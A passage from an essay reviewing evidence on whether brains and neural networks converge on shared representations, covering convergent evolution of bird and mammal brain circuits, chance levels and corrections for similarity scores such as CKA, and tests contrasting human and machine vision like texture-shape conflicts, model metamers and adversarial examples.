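Ravens plan ahead and crows use tools, but birds lack the six-layered neocortex that mammals use for such tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found similar circuits in birds and mammals in the 1960s and concluded that both had inherited them from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. Decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles found that the circuits grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

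In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations by tracking when and where neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals process sensory information in a circuit where one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus (the brain's sensory relay), a second combines them, and a third sends the result elsewhere. In birds, one such circuit lies in an area called the dorsal ventricular ridge.

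| | Mouse neocortex | Chick dorsal ventricular ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Where it forms | upper part of the embryonic pallium | lower part of the embryonic pallium |
| Neurons that receive sensory signals | form after some other neurons | form first |
| Last neurons to form | combine signals in the circuit | mostly lie outside the circuit |

The pallium is a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues contrast it with the cerebellum, whose neurons form in the same order in several vertebrate species, as expected of an inherited structure. They conclude that the pallium's sensory circuits evolved separately and became similar. When they simulated growing networks using the developmental timetables of the mouse and the chick, both networks developed similar spontaneous activity, which they take as a sign of shared functional demands. In Stockholm University's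 *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

The two groups did start with some shared biology, though. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with the other animals, but the excitatory neurons have diverged outside regions related to the hippocampus. A study by Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker also found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain areas develop.

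Biologists still disagree about what the results mean for the older debate. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that researchers also dispute how many regions the pallium has and which ones correspond across species, and the case for separate evolution relies partly on those correspondences.

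If the circuits did evolve separately, they are good evidence that similar demands can lead to similar wiring by different routes. But Tosches concludes only that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. Octopuses solve puzzles and unscrew jars with brains that look very different from ours. This pattern fits the Umwelt hypothesis well, since birds and mammals share far more of their biology with each other than with octopuses.

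Similar wiring doesn't show that a crow and a chimpanzee have the same concepts, because it can carry very different information. For example, the parts of a mouse's neocortex that handle sight and touch are wired similarly.

### Senses that people lack

Some representations have no human counterpart. Migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, bats locate objects by echoes, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, compared with three for colour vision in most people. Bosch and colleagues point out that it would be odd to treat such abilities as incomplete progress towards one ideal model, because they help the animals survive.

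These cases are strong evidence against the claim that every successful animal represents the world in the same way. They are weaker evidence against the view of Huh and colleagues, who accept that systems can't converge if they receive fundamentally different information. A harder case for that view would be two very capable systems that shared the same information and many tasks but still organized the information differently.

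Different senses can also produce similar representations. Sight, touch, whiskers and echoes all reveal solid objects that block an animal's way, and Bosch and colleagues think all animals might share some basic features of this kind. Huh and colleagues cite a study of children who were born blind and, after gaining sight, quickly learned to match shapes they saw with shapes they knew by touch. This suggests that the two senses support compatible representations of shape, at least within one brain.

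### Mirror or map?

The two sides also disagree about what a world model is for. Metaphysical realists hold that the world has a structure independent of any observer, and that an observer can capture it. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. If they are right, a difference between two models means at least one of them has more to learn.

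Pragmatists instead judge a model by its usefulness. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and how to reach it, not the position of every particle. Bosch and colleagues prefer pragmatism mainly because it suits how neuroscientists work, and they don't try to settle the philosophical question.

A realist can agree that tigers ignore particles, since a true map may leave things out. The views come apart when it is useful to merge cases that an accurate model would separate. Suppose a deer hears a rustle that has probability p of being a wolf. Running from nothing costs 1, and staying put when there is a wolf costs 100. The deer should run if

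100p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above about 1 per cent. If running is its only decision, it loses nothing by representing a 2 per cent risk and a 90 per cent risk in the same way. If it must also decide how far to run, the difference matters. As a system's tasks multiply, a useful representation has to keep more of what an accurate one would contain. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many tasks a system has and how much it costs to keep the extra detail.

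Some critics accept the measurements of convergence but not the realist interpretation. *Reality and Practice* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues compare only relations among observations, and that the endpoint they derive is a statistic about which observations occur together. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it describes the shared geometry as a snapshot of human practices, which change over time. Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting in a footnote that the pattern of co-occurrence could itself be the "platonic reality", though the word "reality" then adds little to the mathematics.

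*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. It argues that agreement alone can't establish what a representation is about, and that researchers should also examine the tasks the representation serves.

### One system for every niche

Bosch and colleagues allow for some universal representations, so their disagreement with the convergence view is about how common and important these are. Allowing for them makes the hypothesis as hard to refute as the contravariance principle, unless researchers specify the constraints first and then predict which systems will resemble one another. Bosch and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which researchers look for clusters by testing which networks resemble people, which resemble mice, and how much the two groups overlap.

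Supporters of convergence can reply that a sufficiently general system would contain every niche's representations. Huh and colleagues expect that very few solutions would remain for a network trained on the whole internet and all scientific measurements. Those measurements include ultraviolet images and magnetic readings, so such a network might represent what matters to a bee or a migrating bird as well as what matters to a person.

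Bosch and colleagues doubt that more capacity and data would remove the differences between species, since a bee with a larger brain would still have a bee's body and needs. They accept that a vast model might combine all Umwelts, but predict that the model would need some way to select the information relevant to each one. Only parts of the model would then be good models of any one animal.

In the example of the four animals, a system with more energy could place small and large animals 4 units apart, and mammals and fish 4 units apart too. It would get either distinction wrong only 2 per cent of the time, so it would serve both the heron and the fishmonger. But it would represent the mouse as equally similar to the horse and the minnow. To group the animals as the heron does, it would have to shrink the gap between mammals and fish. A linear map can do that, so linear predictivity would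 count this system as a perfect match for both A and B, while a comparison of pairwise distances would not.

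## How far similarity scores show shared representations

Much of the evidence for convergence consists of similarity scores. To interpret a score, researchers need to know how high two unrelated systems would score on the same measure. On some measures, unrelated systems score far above zero, and their scores rise with the size of the networks.

### What pure noise scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can score higher without being more alike. One is that their layers are wider, meaning they have more units. Suppose two networks have 1,024 units each, and the units respond at random to the same 1,024 pictures. The two networks' responses are unrelated, but any unit in one will still correlate slightly with any unit in the other by chance, typically by about 0.03. CKA squares these correlations before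 adding them, so positive and negative ones can't cancel out. Each square averages only about 0.001, but there are over a million pairs of units, so the squares add up to about 1,024.

CKA divides this total by a similar one for the units within each network. The chance correlations there also come to about 1,024, and each of the 1,024 units correlates perfectly with itself, which adds another 1,024:

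chance CKA ≈ 1,024 / (1,024 + 1,024) = 0.5

Two networks with nothing in common can score 0.5 out of 1 when each layer has as many units as there are pictures. With d units and n pictures, noise scores about d / (n + d). The networks that Gröger and colleagues compared ranged from about a fifth as many units as pictures to eight times as many. Noise would score about 0.16 at the bottom of that range and 0.89 at the top.

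Real networks score lower than this by chance because their activity varies mostly along a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level as

chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of directions in the two layers, which count a direction for less if the activity hardly varies along it. If both are 50, chance CKA is about 0.05 for 1,024 pictures. In the noise example both are about 512, which gives 0.5 again.

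The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on how wide the layers are. It is k / (n − 1) for k neighbours and n pictures, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures.

The other source of inflation is depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. If chance scores followed a normal distribution and the pairs were independent, the best of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but Gröger and colleagues confirmed it with artificial networks made of noise, finding that those with 128 layers got higher best scores than those with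 two.

More capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper. A score that rises with capability could therefore be rising only because of size.

### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, each photograph went with its own caption. Gröger and colleagues reassign the captions at random, so the lighthouse's caption might go with a photograph of a wolf, and compare the networks again. Any agreement that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times, searching for the best pair of layers each time, and set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

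corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, using the same kind of captioned images as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance, which measures how much two arrangements of items still differ after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A comparison of video networks with language models gave a similar result, though the neighbour score rose clearly only for the larger video networks.

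A version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Two networks can apparently both have the dog and the fox as the wolf's nearest neighbours, while one puts them almost on top of the wolf and the other puts them much farther away. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items are near each other. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations between things in his *Categories*. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because two networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

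The correction weakens Huh and colleagues' evidence less than it might appear to, because they relied on the neighbour score. But the learner they describe mathematically would settle on one particular similarity for every pair of items, and the corrected scores give little support to that kind of convergence. Gröger and colleagues also caution that their method tests for evidence of convergence, and that finding little does not prove there is none.

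### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA both covers the whole collection and depends on how similar the items are, while the neighbour score depends only on which items are closest. The global trend may have faded because networks disagree about distances rather than the overall layout.

To separate these possibilities, You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances. They link the two closest items in a network's representation, then the next closest pair, and so on until a single tree connects all the items, skipping any pair that is already connected. Two networks score well if their trees contain the same links, regardless of length. All 204 pairs of networks scored above the chance level estimated by shuffling, and larger networks generally scored higher.

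You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the networks. On a moderate setting, a link that was 10 per cent longer in one network counted for about 0.39 of a full match. The average score fell to 39 per cent of its original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for the tree. Some fall was inevitable, since any mismatch in length lowers the score. The rise in scores with network size also flattened for both, which is more informative than the fall itself. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

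Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the tree barely measures global structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so networks that agree on nearest neighbours automatically share many links. In the vision and language networks they studied, about 88 per cent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The networks also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grew with network size. Shared links in the tree are therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

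They also question whether Gröger and colleagues' correction is fair to CKA. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for the best score, and these are the layers whose activity varies in the most directions. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a best CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. Their corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model ranks second despite its higher original score.

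Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models. This correlation is 1 if every larger model scores higher and −1 if every larger model scores lower.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the best score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

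This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it is limited. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers before picking the best, but it reversed again, to −0.88. So correcting after the search can't be the whole explanation.

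### Choices that change the answer

The neighbour score is better protected against chance, but it also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in a network's activity before rescaling it. Shi and colleagues found that with clipping, the neighbour score in the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models rose with model size (rank correlation 0.84). Without clipping, it fell (−0.92). The correlation for CKA also reversed, from 0.70 with clipping to −1.00 without it. This result covers one model family at one depth, but it shows that even the most robust evidence for convergence can depend on how researchers treat extreme values.

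The score also depends on the size of the collection. Shi and colleagues compared vision networks with language models on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, counting ten neighbours each time. The median score fell from 0.091 on the smallest collection to 0.0085 on the largest. Koepke and colleagues had reported a similar drop in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and concluded that the networks share only coarse structure.

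Part of the fall comes from the question becoming harder. In a small collection, a lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours may include any seaside picture. In a large one, they may all be lighthouses, and the networks have to agree on which ones are most alike. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the score stayed roughly stable. The chance level also falls as the collection grows:

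10 / 255 ≈ 0.039 and 10 / 16,383 ≈ 0.0006

The score therefore went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times that level, even though the score itself fell by nine tenths. The networks share far more of their closest matches than unrelated networks would, but nearly all of those matches still differ between them.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that networks might share neighbours but not distances because each represents an item by adding up directions for its attributes. For a wolf, these might be "animal", "furry" and "wild". A fox has all three attributes, but a tuna is not furry. If networks use the same attributes but weight them differently, most will still place the wolf closer to the fox than to the tuna, but the exact distances will vary.

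On this account, some disagreement is error from too little data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text networks agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if each network had only a rough estimate of words that were rare in its training data.

They also think that wider networks may really be more alike, because more units leave room for each attribute to have its own direction without interfering with the others. In 30 models, the attribute directions they extracted overlapped less in wider networks. This is a reason not to dismiss every increase in similarity with width as noise. It doesn't undermine the shuffling correction, which uses the networks' actual activity and so doesn't assume that the activity resembles noise.

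### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling shows what networks would score if their inputs were unrelated. Researchers can also compare networks that see the same inputs but haven't learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models and to versions of those models with random weights. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The untrained models also had a higher neighbour score, using five neighbours, of 0.592 compared with 0.435.

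Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design and that training makes them less similar. Their CKA scores lack the shuffling correction, so chance may account for some of those scores. Chance can't account for the neighbour scores, because the chance level with five neighbours is only 5 / 799, or about 0.006. Elsewhere in the paper, the trained models have average CKA scores between 0.83 and 0.90 on groups of the same problems, and they don't explain why the figure is only 0.612 here.

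Even if the result holds up, the trained models' agreement may come from training rather than be left over from their design. Untrained models could agree because random weights preserve simple properties of the text, such as its length or its last word. Training might replace that agreement with weaker agreement about meaning. Similarly, two people who can't read Chinese might agree perfectly when sorting Chinese poems by length. Two scholars sorting the same poems by theme might agree only partly, but their agreement would reflect more of the poems' content.

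The result also applies most directly to comparisons between language models, which have similar designs and received the same problems. A vision network and a language model process different inputs, so there is less reason to expect their representations to be similar before training. Still, researchers who report that two trained networks are similar should also report how similar they were before training.

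Usama and Chang found that the models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830). This is the opposite of what one would expect if models agreed because they had learned what the world is like. Mathematics did follow the expected pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because there are few correct ways to do a sum but many ways to answer a common-sense question, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

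They also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 5.5 per cent of answers on problems that at least ten models had solved. By contrast, switching off a single attention head, one of the parts of a transformer that move information between words, changed as many as 63 per cent of answers in one model.

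Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. But the probe did only slightly better than guessing, so there may have been little shared information to remove, and the same information may have remained in other directions. The experiment is better evidence that researchers can't use similarity scores to identify which parts of a model produce its answers.

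### Strong features and matching backgrounds

CKA and linear predictivity give most weight to whatever makes a system's activity vary most. Suppose two networks have two units each. In both, the first unit is 3 for a bright picture and −3 for a dark one. In one network the second unit is 1 for mammals and −1 for fish, and in the other it is 1 for dangerous animals and −1 for harmless ones. If brightness, species and danger are unrelated in the test pictures, then

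CKA = 3⁴ / (3⁴ + 1⁴) = 81/82 ≈ 0.99

Linear predictivity is 0.9 in both directions, even though the only thing the networks have in common is that they encode brightness. If they shared only the weaker feature instead, CKA would be about 0.01.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute both simple and complicated features of the same inputs. After training, the simple features tended to account for much more of the variation in the networks' activity, even when the networks had learned both kinds equally well. Two systems may therefore get a high similarity score mainly because they represent the same simple features, or a low score even though they represent the same complicated ones.

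The choice of test pictures can also raise similarity scores. If every wolf in a collection stands in snow, every camel stands on sand and every tuna swims in the sea, one network might represent only the animals and another only the backgrounds. Both would group the pictures in the same way, so RSA, which correlates the networks' tables of dissimilarities, could give a very high score. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that systems that relied on different features got high scores because those features occurred together in the test images.

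Shuffling the pairs doesn't correct for shared sensitivity to brightness or for pictures that show wolves only in snow. Either can make two networks group the pictures alike, and because that similarity disappears when researchers shuffle the pairs, it counts as genuine. To find out which features the networks share, researchers need pictures that separate the possibilities, such as a camel in snow.

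### Predicting in both directions

These problems also affect comparisons with brains, which often use linear predictivity. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) reports that networks with very different designs predict the activity of neurons in the monkey visual system almost equally well, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03 between their scores. One exception was the early visual area V1, where networks built to imitate that area did significantly better. Either most designs resemble the brain about equally, or the measure is poor at distinguishing them.

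Muzellec and Kar (2025) argue in *Reverse Predictivity* that a network can get a high similarity score even if much of its activity has no counterpart in the brain, because a linear map can pick out the units that help predict a neuron and ignore the rest. They therefore also used neurons to predict the network's units. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026.

Muzellec and Kar recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, which helps them recognize objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylized forms.

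The best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units much less well. Muzellec and Kar call the units that the neurons can predict "common" and those they cannot "unique". They found no such asymmetry when they used one monkey's neurons to predict another's.

The comparison between monkeys provides a standard for how well two similar systems should do. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes using it as a general test, which a model passes if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. A network fails this test if many of its units can't be predicted from brain activity, however well the network predicts that activity.

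The asymmetry could come from the recordings. Researchers can read every unit in a network without noise but can record only a small, noisy sample of neurons. Some of the "unique" units might have counterparts among the neurons that the electrodes missed. The comparison between monkeys doesn't rule this out by itself, because the recordings from both monkeys have the same limitation, so one would expect symmetric results. Using the same number of units and neurons in both directions would be a more direct check.

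Behavioural data provide some independent evidence that the distinction is real. In a related conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar report that the units that neurons predicted best were also better at predicting which objects humans and macaques would confuse or tell apart. If the other units were unpredictable only because the electrodes missed the relevant neurons, there would be no obvious reason for them to be worse at predicting behaviour.

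Kar concludes that today's networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a unit with no counterpart in one part of the brain might have one elsewhere, and the network might barely use that unit. The result better supports caution about one-way scores.

A harder test is to use a network to control neurons' responses. Researchers use the network to generate an image that should make certain neurons respond in a certain way, then show the image to an animal and record the response. In a 2026 conference abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues report that networks that accurately predict neurons' responses to natural images vary widely in how well they do on this test. A network can predict those responses from the wrong features if they usually occur alongside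 the right ones. Generated images may combine features in ways that never occur in natural photographs, so those predictions can fail.

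## Where human and machine vision differ under test

A picture of a camel in snow can show whether a network represents the animal or the background. Researchers have built several kinds of image that likewise distinguish between strategies that give the same answers on ordinary photographs. For example, a system that relies on outlines and one that relies on texture will both recognize a normal cat. But if a picture shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, the first will usually answer "cat" and the second "elephant".

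### A cat with an elephant's skin

In the 2010s, many researchers thought that vision networks recognized objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. They chose 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, all of which the four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

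Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted their 1,000 categories into the same 16. The score is

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out any answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture.

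| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People and networks had both recognized almost all of the original pictures, so nothing in those results hinted at such a large difference.

The training task may explain the networks' answers. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can use only 9-by-9-pixel patches of a picture, not how they fit together. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do much of the task without learning what a whole cat looks like. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless, its shape share rose to 81 per cent.

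### What the texture score left out

Later studies found faults in the test. In the repainted images, the new texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised the shape scores of unchanged networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned more about shape.

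Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the images are also hard for people to recognize. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, participants' agreement was 0.73 when they identified shapes and only 0.29 when they identified textures. So people may have chosen shape in the original experiment partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

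The score also does not measure how often a network identifies either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets a shape share of 80 per cent, the same as one that identifies the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent.

Limiting the possible answers also affects the results. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it will count as answering "cat" when "rabbit" isn't on the list. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent when they could choose any label. With a restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. These averages imply that shape's share of the answers that matched either shape or texture rose from 16 to 40 per cent, so the restriction made the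 networks look less dependent on texture than they were.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. They record how highly a network ranks the correct label, so that first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. With S as the average for shape pictures and T as the average for texture pictures,

texture preference = T / (S + T)

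ResNet-50 gets 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the older one.

These two numbers measure different things. Each new picture contains only shape or only texture, so it tests how well a network can use that cue alone, not which cue it follows when the two conflict. A network could use both equally well and still favor texture in a conflict. The shape and texture pictures also come from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, and another choice of categories could change how the two cues compare. The new result refutes the idea that ResNet-50 can't use shape, but it doesn't overturn the finding that the network usually follows texture when the cues conflict.

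However, "biased towards texture" no longer describes vision networks in general. Kim and colleagues found that all the versions they tested of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images to captions, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, preferred shape on the new test. On the older test, two of the three OpenCLIP versions had no significant preference. DINOv2 also came closer than a convolutional network to people's judgements of how similar geometric shapes are, according to *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*.

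But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of images with conflicting cues, while networks guided by language during training relied on texture much less. These studies tested networks that encode images, so they don't show how the large multimodal models of 2026 would answer.

### Images that only one network recognizes

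Unlike the texture test, the method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) doesn't start from a guess about how people and networks might differ. In colour science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. A model metamer is an input synthesized so that a network's internal response to it nearly matches its response to a different, natural input.

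To make a model metamer, researchers record a network's activity at a chosen layer while it processes a natural picture, such as a photograph of a bear. They then give the network random noise and use gradient descent to adjust the pixels, leaving the weights unchanged, until the noise produces nearly the same activity at that layer. Later layers receive only this activity, so they also respond in nearly the same way, and the network classifies the adjusted noise as a bear.

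For example, a unit that adds two numbers responds with 8 to both (3, 5) and (8, 0). Later layers that depend only on this unit can't tell the pairs apart. If the network is trained on natural photographs in which the second number is always 2 more than the first, (8, 0) never comes up, so confusing it with (3, 5) doesn't increase the network's training error. A person whose visual system kept both numbers would still see a difference.

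Feather and colleagues asked only whether people would put the metamer in the same one of 16 categories as the original. Requiring the two to look identical to people would have been too strict, because people use vision for much more than naming objects.

For all ten standard vision networks tested, people recognized fewer of the metamers made from later layers. At the last stages, they did little better than chance (1 in 16), and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for two networks that recognize spoken words and for vision networks trained without labels. Training on repainted photographs made no difference, so the texture bias isn't the cause. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, made metamers easier to recognize, but people still recognized them less well than natural images.

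A network's score for predicting brain activity was also a poor guide to whether people would recognize its metamers. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting neurons' responses to natural images and controlling those responses with generated images.

Other networks usually failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and the metamers that people found hard were generally hard for other networks too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch with human vision is specific to each network. This limits what we can infer from the convergence that Huh and colleagues measured with photographs and captions. Two networks can place the same photographs near each other but ignore different changes to a picture, so their agreement may not extend beyond natural images.

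The idiosyncrasy of networks' metamers also complicates the comparison with people, because every person may also have private metamers that nobody else would recognize. No one can check, because making them requires a full record of a system's connections and responses. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to design and training made metamers less specific to each network, so a system that recognizes objects doesn't have to be this idiosyncratic. That is a fair point about networks, but it doesn't show that people lack private metamers.

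A network that fails the test cannot be a full account of how people recognize things, but passing is only weak evidence that it is one, since a program that merely copied every pixel would also pass. *MAME* (2026) describes metamers as a widely used tool for comparing models with people, but the results above come from networks available by 2023. Five of the ten networks were trained on larger datasets than the standard ImageNet set, and people's recognition of their metamers also declined.

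### Patterns that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give the wrong answer, sometimes by a change too small for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these errors come from patterns that do predict the correct label but that people can't interpret, rather than from simple malfunctions. They call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

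A simplified example shows how a pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and that each is brighter than average by 0.02 in pictures of cats and darker by 0.02 in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, so no single pixel is any use. But the average of all 10,000 varies by only

1 / √10,000 = 0.01

A network that checks whether a picture's average pixel value is above or below zero will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Darkening every pixel in a cat picture by 0.04 changes each one by only 4 per cent of its normal variation, but it moves the expected average from 0.02 to −0.02, and the network will nearly always answer "dog".

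Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such patterns. They altered images to make a network give a chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. For example, a picture of a dog might be changed invisibly and labelled "cat". The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on such images could classify new, unaltered photographs. The networks must have learned something about real cats from changes that people couldn't see. When the researchers removed the fragile patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

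This experiment is good evidence that networks can use information in images that people overlook. Unlike the metamers, it also suggests that networks can share features with one another that they don't share with people. Adversarial images made for one network often fool others with different designs and training data, which makes sense if they have all learned the same hidden patterns.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Fooling a network therefore doesn't prove that the network has found a real pattern in the world.

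### The cow-shaped mug

In the experiments so far, the network's answer usually looks like the mistake, but in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019), the network came closer to the truth than part of the human brain did. The researchers collected nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object and an object made to look like the animal. One set had a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

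The study compared each system's similarity table with two ideal ones. The cow mug belongs with the mug in the "true category" table, because neither is alive, and with the cow in the "appearance" table. People gave their judgements by arranging the pictures on a screen by similarity, and the network results came from the last layer.

| | Correlation with true category | Correlation with appearance |
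|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

Brain scans of 16 people gave the opposite result. In ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region that helps people recognize objects, appearance matched the activity significantly better than true category did. This held even while participants were judging whether each image showed a living animal, which required them to count the cow mug as an object. In the front part of the region, the response to the cow mug was more like the response to the cow than the responses to other animals, but it wasn't reliably more like the response to the plain mug than the responses to other objects.

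The networks were better than this part of the cortex at separating living things from objects, although nobody had trained them to make that distinction. So a difference between a network and the brain isn't always a fault in the network. It isn't necessarily a fault in the brain either, since the mug was made to look like a cow, and for most of human history, mistaking an object for an animal probably did less harm than missing a real one.

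The experiment also shows that "the human representation" can mean more than one thing. Like the networks, people favoured true category in their judgements, which differed from the responses of their visual cortex. Making a network more like that part of the cortex could therefore make its judgements less like people's. Anyone who calls a network human-like has to specify which human measurement it matches.

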